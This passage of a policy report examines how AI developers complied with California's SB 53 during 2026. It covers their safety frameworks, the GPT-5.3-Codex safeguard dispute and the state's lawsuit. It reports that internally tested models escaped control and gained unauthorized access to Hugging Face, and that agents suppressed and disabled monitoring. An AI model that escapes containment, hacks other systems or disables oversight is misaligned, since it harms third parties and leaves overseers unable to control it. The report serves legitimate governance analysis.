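| Dynatomics | 73,400 square feet leased in Palo Alto | About December 2025, after the signing |

Only the last two decisions could have been made with the final law in mind, and of those two companies, only xAI is on the list of large frontier developers. Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, also signed a Bay Area lease that autumn, according to CoStar News' *Deals show Elon Musk is still expanding in California despite high-profile exit* (2025).

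The wider property market was recovering from a low point. In 2025, for the first time since 2021, more companies moved into research and development space on the San Francisco Peninsula than left it, according to CBRE figures cited by The Real Deal. But nearly 25% of that space was still vacant, so companies had plenty of room to expand there.

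## How did developers publish the required frameworks?

Five of the six companies on the working list of large frontier developers published or revised a safety framework between December 2025 and June 2026. All six already had voluntary policies of this kind before SB 53, which gave these documents legal force and specified what they must cover. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for regulators and kept their older policies. The frameworks differ greatly in how much an outsider could check. xAI removed its only numerical limits six months after publishing them.

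### What must a framework contain?

A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists in full:

- how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the mitigations it applies once it has assessed a model against those thresholds
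- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
- the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
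- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The law sets no standard for these descriptions, so a company that only reserves the right to consult outside experts has arguably covered that subject.

A stricter rule requires a company to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. That section of the law does not define "material," but it would be hard to argue that deleting a numerical safety limit is not a material change.

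Developers must describe and justify their redactions, but this rule has had little effect so far because the frameworks that OpenAI, Google and xAI published contain no marked redactions. The rule covers only information that a company wrote into its framework and then removed, so a company can avoid it by never including the information.

### Who published what?

| Company | Document | Date | New or adapted? | Notable changes and gaps |
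|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | New, alongside a voluntary policy | Covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control; later also harmful manipulation |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025; revised 30 June 2026 | Adapted | First version had two numerical limits; the revision has none |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | Adapted | Wider coverage of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks |
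| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adapted | Earlier warning levels and tighter security; very short on governance |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | About May 2026 | New, alongside a voluntary policy | Three tiers for most risks; no tiers for manipulation |
| Microsoft | Voluntary policy | Before the law | Unclear | Had capability thresholds before the law |
| Amazon | Voluntary policy | Before the law | Unclear | Had capability thresholds before the law |

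Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI dated its framework two days before the law took effect.

OpenAI published its document months later, and it is unclear which document served as its framework at the start of 2026. In February, OpenAI maintained that it was complying with SB 53, according to a Fortune (2026) article about a watchdog group's accusation, so it presumably regarded an existing document as its framework. The most likely candidate is its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy that it still uses.

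Public accounts of Meta's update give little detail. CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the date of Meta's announcement, and AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* summarizes it. Meta announced the framework together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark, so the model's launch may explain the timing better than SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three risk levels in Meta's earlier framework, each tied to a decision: release the model, do not release it, or stop developing it.

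Amazon is not on the working list, but it easily exceeds the revenue threshold and would be covered if it trained a large enough model.

### One policy or two?

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI likewise designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. When OpenAI announced the new document, it said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

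Splitting commitments between the frontier AI framework and other documents affects what California can enforce, because the penalty for breaking commitments applies only to the framework. If a company makes its more ambitious promises in a different document, breaking them is not obviously a violation. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers voluntary policies, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company that openly drops a voluntary promise has not made a false statement.

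Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 as the fifth version since 2023. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework, so the company presumably did not have to justify the changes to California. The policy provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. California can't directly enforce these promises unless the compliance framework repeats them.

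However, Anthropic's mandatory compliance framework is enforceable and covers some risks that the company's voluntary thresholds leave out. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The compliance framework also assesses cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, according to Anthropic's summary of its commitments.

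Google kept a single policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions SB 53 only in a footnote, in the address of an Anthropic web page, so readers cannot tell whether Google considers the document to be the framework that California requires. If it is, Google has exposed its whole policy to enforcement, which Anthropic and OpenAI avoided doing. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, tentatively welcomed Google's choice and argued that companies did not need to separate the two kinds of document.

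Google announced the previous version of its policy on 22 September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a week before Newsom signed SB 53, so it had a framework in place on 1 January without publishing anything new. The April revision added "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment when a model could cause significant harm, before it reaches the "critical" level for severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that could help attackers, adding measures such as dedicated teams to watch for insider threats.

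Google's change log also lists an added description of internal governance. SB 53 requires one, so the earlier version may not have met that requirement for three and a half months. The log gives almost no reasons for the changes.

### xAI's two frameworks

xAI's first framework was the most explicit about California. xAI (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53, reproduced the law's definition of catastrophic risk and set two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

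- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test.
- It must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

The second limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. But it still had some value because an outsider could run MASK and check the result. xAI also planned to add thresholds for other tests.

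The June revision, xAI (2026), instead removes both limits and does not mention California's law. It does not list or justify the changes, so its readers would not know that the limits had existed. xAI may have published a justification elsewhere.

xAI's new framework refers to risk tiers that it does not set out. xAI writes that in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category." OpenAI's framework contains the same words, but OpenAI describes its tiers. xAI also removed the December version's section on third-party review and its statement about assessing risks before internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to address both subjects.

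xAI did strengthen other parts. The December framework aimed to protect model weights from a "motivated non-state actor," while the June one adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The difficulty is that xAI decides what "acceptable" means, and the public no longer has a number to compare with the results.

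### How dangerous is too dangerous? The cyber threshold

The companies' thresholds for cyberattacks show how differently they have met the same requirement.

OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattack capability. A tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources, or assists with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model lets small organizations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets." A tier 3 model with access to tools can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, against many well-protected critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model also reaches tier 3 if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

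Google's framework sets one critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale." Uplift means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI. The framework does not put a number on "severe."

xAI has never published a cyber threshold. In December it reported that independent tests placed its models below a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse requests with clear criminal intent. By June it was writing that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift." It promised tests, refusal training, filters and monitoring, but named no level of capability at which it would hold a model back.

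A model that lets a small criminal group automate break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies would fit OpenAI's tier 2. Whether it qualified under Google's policy would depend on an estimate of how much extra harm to expect and whether that amount counts as severe, and two careful analysts could easily disagree. xAI's policy has no threshold that the model could meet.

OpenAI is less specific about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. It promises safeguards suited to the model's capabilities and no deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but its framework does not assign particular safeguards to each tier. If a Google model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case (an argument, open to assessment, that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level) before releasing it widely, and its framework recommends a specific security standard for the weights.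 An outsider could therefore predict Google's response better than OpenAI's, although it would be easier to tell when an OpenAI model had crossed a threshold.

Google's promise has a large exception, though. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. If every developer did this, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

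### Outside assessment, internal use and governance

The companies wrote much less about some of the other required subjects. The table compares the latest versions from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | May seek advice from independent evaluators and other experts | Involves outside parties where required or appropriate | No specific section |
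| Internal use | Covers some internal deployments, for the risk that models evade oversight | Reviews high-risk internal deployments of models that pass certain thresholds | No specific section |
| Model weights | Encryption, monitoring and approval by several people | Security levels based on a scale from the research organization RAND | Encryption, limits on access and real-time monitoring |
| Incident response | A separate response plan, with a check on legal duties to report | Brief references to response and reporting | Lists ways of detecting incidents and possible responses |
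| Governance | Names the responsible companies and the board committee that oversees changes | One paragraph that names no decision-maker | Unnamed "risk owners" and legal reviews |

None of the three frameworks requires an outside assessment before every major release. A company that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that in its transparency report.

OpenAI's framework appears to cover internal use more narrowly than SB 53 does. The statute refers to catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evasion of oversight as one example. The framework covers internally used models only "in some cases," and only for the risk that they evade oversight. This gap could matter in practice, because the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal OpenAI test.

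Google's governance section is the clearest example of addressing a required topic while disclosing little about it. Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and procedures for escalating concerns. The GovAI researcher pointed out that it does not disclose who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Transparency reports

SB 53's transparency report requirement changed existing practice less than its framework requirement did, because developers can use system cards as the reports and Anthropic was already publishing detailed ones before the law. OpenAI uses the same type of document, called a Safety and Security Model Report, for both California and the EU, and publishes further details in its system cards.

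SB 53 matters mainly because it makes disclosure compulsory and sets a deadline. In its December framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" test results, but the law requires it to publish at least a summary of its risk assessments.

Developers still decide when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. Google says it compares the new version's general capabilities with those of the last version it fully assessed, and may run automated tests to confirm that the new one remains below its thresholds. It does a full assessment if the model is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Outsiders can ask about this procedure, but they can't repeat the judgment without Google's test results.

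Another limit is that SB 53 requires Meta to summarize its own safety assessments but not to let anyone else repeat them. In its safety report on Muse Spark, Meta reported strong safeguards and no evidence that the model could act autonomously in ways that posed a risk of loss of control, according to AllMind.

### How did independent graders score the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic assessment. It came out in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score.

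Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to a lack of technical knowledge.

| Area | Best practice among the 12 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Mitigations and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
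| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic received 75%.

These percentages measure what each document promises, not how safe the company is, so a careless company with a detailed policy could score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment and looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Low scores were to be expected, because the industries used for comparison have had decades to develop their rules.

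The grades cover voluntary policies from before SB 53, so they can't show whether the law improved them. But several weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues identified remain in the later documents. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, partly because the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Google and xAI still do this. OpenAI now includes the law's figures for deaths and property damage in its definition of severe harm, which makes the size of the harm measurable, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

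The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 addresses this problem most directly through its 30-day rule. OpenAI has promised to publish a log of changes with justifications, which it might not have done without the rule. xAI's June revision has the same defect the researchers criticized in the voluntary policies.

The GovAI researcher who reviewed Google's April revision gave no scores but judged it a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the earlier warning levels and tighter security. But the researcher found the governance section thin and the policy still dependent on Google's internal judgment. The researcher also criticized Google for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons, which is all that separates the tracked level from the critical one.

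### Would companies have published them anyway?

Most companies on the working list would probably have had a public safety framework in 2026 even without SB 53. Developers made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published a framework, more than half of them that year. The twelve included Cohere and G42, which are not on the working list.

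METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the existing safety policies, including those of all six companies on the working list. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also reports that 11 policies covered the security of model weights. SB 53 therefore required little that was new on either subject. No covered developer on the working list published its first safety policy because of the law.

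That was partly by design, because the voluntary policies influenced the law at least as much as it influenced them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concluded that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice.

The EU's Code of Practice may also explain the newer documents. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. In August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter. Its steps are to identify risks, analyze them and decide whether to accept them. OpenAI's framework and xAI's June revision follow the same order.

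The risks that companies chose to cover also help separate the influence of SB 53 from that of the EU's code. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, but OpenAI's framework covers it. xAI added it in June, with a footnote crediting the term to the EU's code. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December but has since added it. These additions are hard to attribute to California.

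Other evidence points to SB 53. In the last two weeks of December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic and xAI both published frameworks that named it. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. SB 53 probably determined when those two frameworks appeared and some of what they covered, while the EU probably had more influence on OpenAI's framework and xAI's revision.

The California and EU systems also differ in what the public can see. OpenAI describes its document as the complete framework that California requires but only a public summary of the one it prepares for the EU. European officials may therefore receive a more detailed account than Californians do. But SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, so outsiders can compare versions and see, for example, that xAI's later text no longer contains the limits.

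The clearest change since January 2026 is that a large frontier developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework. Before then, a company that ignored its own policy risked only its reputation. In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that the law ensures that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later." xAI's June revision is an early test of that claim, because SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework only if it explains why.

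The law does not require any official to check compliance routinely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

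## Did developers keep to their frameworks, and was the law enforced?

Outsiders cannot confidently tell whether developers kept to their frameworks in 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards its own policy required, and the two still disagree about what the policy meant. In July OpenAI's models hacked another company, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the hack in November, but the caption of the complaint cites two older laws and not SB 53.

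### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity," according to Fortune (2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but applied the rating because it could not rule that out.

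The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not met this requirement. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

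### Which reading fits the framework better?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table that lists the risk each capability creates and the safeguards for it. The safeguards entry for High cybersecurity capability includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

Autonomy appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model that could get around its technical safeguards might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

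The wording favors the Midas Project's reading. The cybersecurity safeguards entry already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another. OpenAI's reading would also make the entry mostly redundant, because a separate table already lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High in any category. The Midas Project's reading avoids this overlap, since a High cybersecurity rating requires the report whether or not the model is autonomous, while a High rating in biology or AI self-improvement requires it only if the model is also autonomous.

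At least one outside reader had understood the policy this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably."

OpenAI's reading fits the policy's purpose better. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific," and the only misalignment risk described in that row depends on autonomy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape its developer's control, however good it is at hacking.

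OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning explicit in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release, instead of calling the criteria ambiguous. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he added. The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defense, because the company explained the rule in the same document that announced the model it applied to.

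The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Under the stricter one, OpenAI needed evidence that its safeguards were sufficient, but it could still have made the same argument about autonomy, because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can use. It would have had to present that argument in a formal report, with evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk, for its Safety Advisory Group to review. OpenAI states in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for such a report, because the monitoring checked the model's activity only afterward and could not prevent harm, so OpenAI would have had to rely on other evidence.

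### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

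The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, while its predecessor solved eight. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

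However, a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked many defenses that real networks have. The security company Irregular ran a harder test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, but was seldom deceptive otherwise.

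OpenAI's conclusion was therefore defensible. But without a threshold, no test result could have shown it was wrong, and outsiders had to trust the company's experts. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets."

### Did OpenAI break the law?

A violation would require, first, that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. It probably did in February, before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. But the Preparedness Framework was an imperfect match for the law, because it defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

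A court would then have to choose between the two readings. OpenAI's sincerity would help it only partly, because in AGORA's copy of the law, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The penalty for that failure depends on how severe the violation is, so a sincere misreading of an unclear sentence would presumably bring a penalty much smaller than the $1 million maximum.

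The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its announcements about OpenAI in the autumn concerned the July hack. The Codex dispute could have been the first test of whether a company may decide what its own framework means after the fact, and no court has ruled on that question.

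The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which safety promises "give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this subject, so its account is more advocacy than neutral audit. Still, xAI also retreated from a specific promise in June, when it removed the numerical limits from its framework.

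### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law.

The July incident partly matched most of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident.

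| Category | What matched | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | Unauthorized access, but to another company's systems | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage |
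| Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Models got past OpenAI's controls | Deception of OpenAI, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The second row shows the gap most clearly. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and both happened in this incident. But the category covers only actual harm, and the incident fell far short of the required scale.

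*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that state officials concluded the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Their decision must have depended on the deception category, the only one that does not require actual harm. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but the July test measured hacking ability, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. It is harder to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than merely got past its controls. The state would also have had to find that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a reasonable case that it did, since the models showed they could attack a real company unaided, but Arnold and Llerena doubted it.

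SB 53 therefore mostly leaves out near misses. Yet a model that escapes exposes much the same weakness in a developer's controls whether it does little damage or a great deal. The public learned of all three companies' incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

Wiener said Newsom should have accepted his stricter original, SB 1047, according to Pho.

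### Did the hack breach OpenAI's framework?

A developer can break SB 53 without having a reportable incident, because the law requires it to follow its framework even if no harm results. The July hack raised two questions about OpenAI's commitments.

One question was whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached it, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

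The other question, whether OpenAI had misalignment safeguards, goes back to February. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High for cybersecurity, and the models reportedly operated independently for days. If so, they seem to have met both conditions OpenAI had set for those safeguards. Johnston's reply, in effect, was to ask where the safeguards were now. OpenAI may have had safeguards that failed, which would be a different fault from having none.

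The answers to these two questions don't settle whether OpenAI broke SB 53. By July, OpenAI had a separate framework for regulators, which covers internal use of models, but only for the risk that they evade oversight. What happened in July was close to that, so the state could plausibly argue that the commitment applied. But the framework's promises are less specific than the older policy's, so a breach would be harder to prove.

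### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

State officials outside California reacted first. In a multistate letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. His office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

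On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

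The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, which suggests that Bonta saw the older laws as his main tools. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law allows the state to base a claim on a business's violation of another statute.

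The likely reason is that they offer more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines and does not mention court orders to change how a company tests its models or the surrender of profits. SB 53 also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it would not protect OpenAI from this suit.

The case was the largest known legal threat from the state of California to a frontier developer in 2026, and it rested mainly on laws that long predate SB 53. A developer would have faced much the same risk if Newsom had vetoed the bill. This matters for the predictions about investment because opponents worried about the legal risk SB 53 would create.

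Bonta's complaint also refers to a more recent problem. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's deception category than the July hack does. The law would have required OpenAI to report it to Cal OES within 15 days if the agents had used deception and had shown materially increased catastrophic risk.

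### What can the public see?

The public might not know whether OpenAI filed such a report. Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or reports from protected employees. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the law's transparency rules do not provide full public visibility.

The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027. Cal OES must summarize incidents, and the Attorney General must summarize reports from employees. Both summaries go to the legislature and the governor, and cover only reports that officials have reviewed.

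Penalties are easier to observe because the Attorney General has to bring a civil lawsuit to collect one, and a contested case would normally appear in public court records. A retaliation lawsuit by an employee would usually be public too. But an investigation that ended without a lawsuit might never become known.

### What would an absence of penalties show?

If no developer had yet been fined under SB 53, that would be useful evidence against the prediction that fines would burden developers. It would be much weaker evidence that they had followed their frameworks.

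Without routine inspections, a violation can easily go unnoticed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the six companies on the working list broke its framework once in 2026, and that the Attorney General had a one in ten chance of discovering each breach and suing over it within the year. The chance of seeing no lawsuits at all would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 53%

Even if every company had broken its framework, an empty record would then be slightly more likely than not. The real odds of detection are unknown and surely vary by promise. It is much easier to check whether a company published a document than whether it tested a model carefully before using it internally.

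Other explanations are possible. Companies may have written vague frameworks that are hard to break, or changed a commitment before it became inconvenient. The Attorney General may prefer to use stronger laws, as he appears to have done in November. SB 53 is also less than a year old, so an investigation that began in the spring could still be open.

### Did late amendments weaken whistleblower protection?

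Because the state relies heavily on tips, it matters which employees can safely give them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An analysis by the California Legislature dated the last Assembly amendments to 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote, and still described the bill as creating "enhanced whistleblower protections."

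The final text protects only a "covered employee," someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the Codex dispute, that definition would cover many of the people best placed to know whether OpenAI had followed its framework, such as the staff who judged the model's autonomy. It may not cover an engineer who maintains the computers a company uses to test its models, though that engineer might be the first to notice an insecure test environment.

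Those engineers still have some protection, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees outside the safety team who report violations of the act. Protection is weakest for those who see a serious danger that breaks no law. This could matter because, as the July incident shows, a developer can lose control of a model without having to report it.

For employees who qualify, the protection is fairly strong. An employee has to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have taken the same action anyway. A large developer must also give monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the whole scheme, though it fairly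 describes what the law offers most of a developer's staff.

### Newsom's executive order

Newsom's September order, N-9-26, gave state agencies until 16 November to make recommendations. Bonta sued OpenAI on the day of the deadline. Two subjects of the recommendations, incident reporting and independent verification, are directly relevant to the events of 2026.

Wider reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, depending on how the state defined a near miss. With independent verification, California would no longer have to rely on tips and press reports to learn whether a company had followed its framework. In the Codex dispute, an outside evaluator could have tested OpenAI's claim about autonomy, but would not have settled what the framework's wording meant. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also concluded in their November report that California needed stronger evaluation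 of AI models and had to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

The order alone cannot change SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the law, Cal OES has no power to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, so it does not have to consider that definition. Until the legislature amends the law, a developer whose model repeats the July hack would probably still have no duty to report it.

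## What did compliance cost, and did developers change their view of the law?

No covered developer seems to have published how much it spends to comply with SB 53, and no official body has measured the cost. The closest estimate, for a stricter New York bill, is well under 1% of revenue even for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Developers kept releasing models at a fast pace in 2026, and the year's two best-known pauses had other stated reasons. OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law.

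### Official estimates

The official figures cover the state's own costs but not those of companies. In the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of 20 August 2025, the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. A second agency estimated that planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would cost $2.5 million.

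Even the state's figures are out of date. They are based on the July draft, which required the Department of Justice to collect incident reports and audit summaries. Legislators then moved the collection of incident reports to Cal OES and dropped the audits, but the California Legislature's final floor analysis repeated the old figures and included none for Cal OES.

Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, argued that a single successful enforcement action would more than pay for the state's costs. That was plausible while the maximum fine was $10 million. Under the final law, the state would need two maximum fines a year to cover the Department of Justice's annual costs of $2 million.

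The sponsors also expected compliance to cost companies little, calling the requirements "minimal" compared with existing voluntary practice. Anthropic agreed. All six companies on the working list already had safety policies, so the cost of SB 53 is only the cost of what it added, such as legal review, regular summaries for Cal OES and an anonymous reporting channel.

### An estimate from New York

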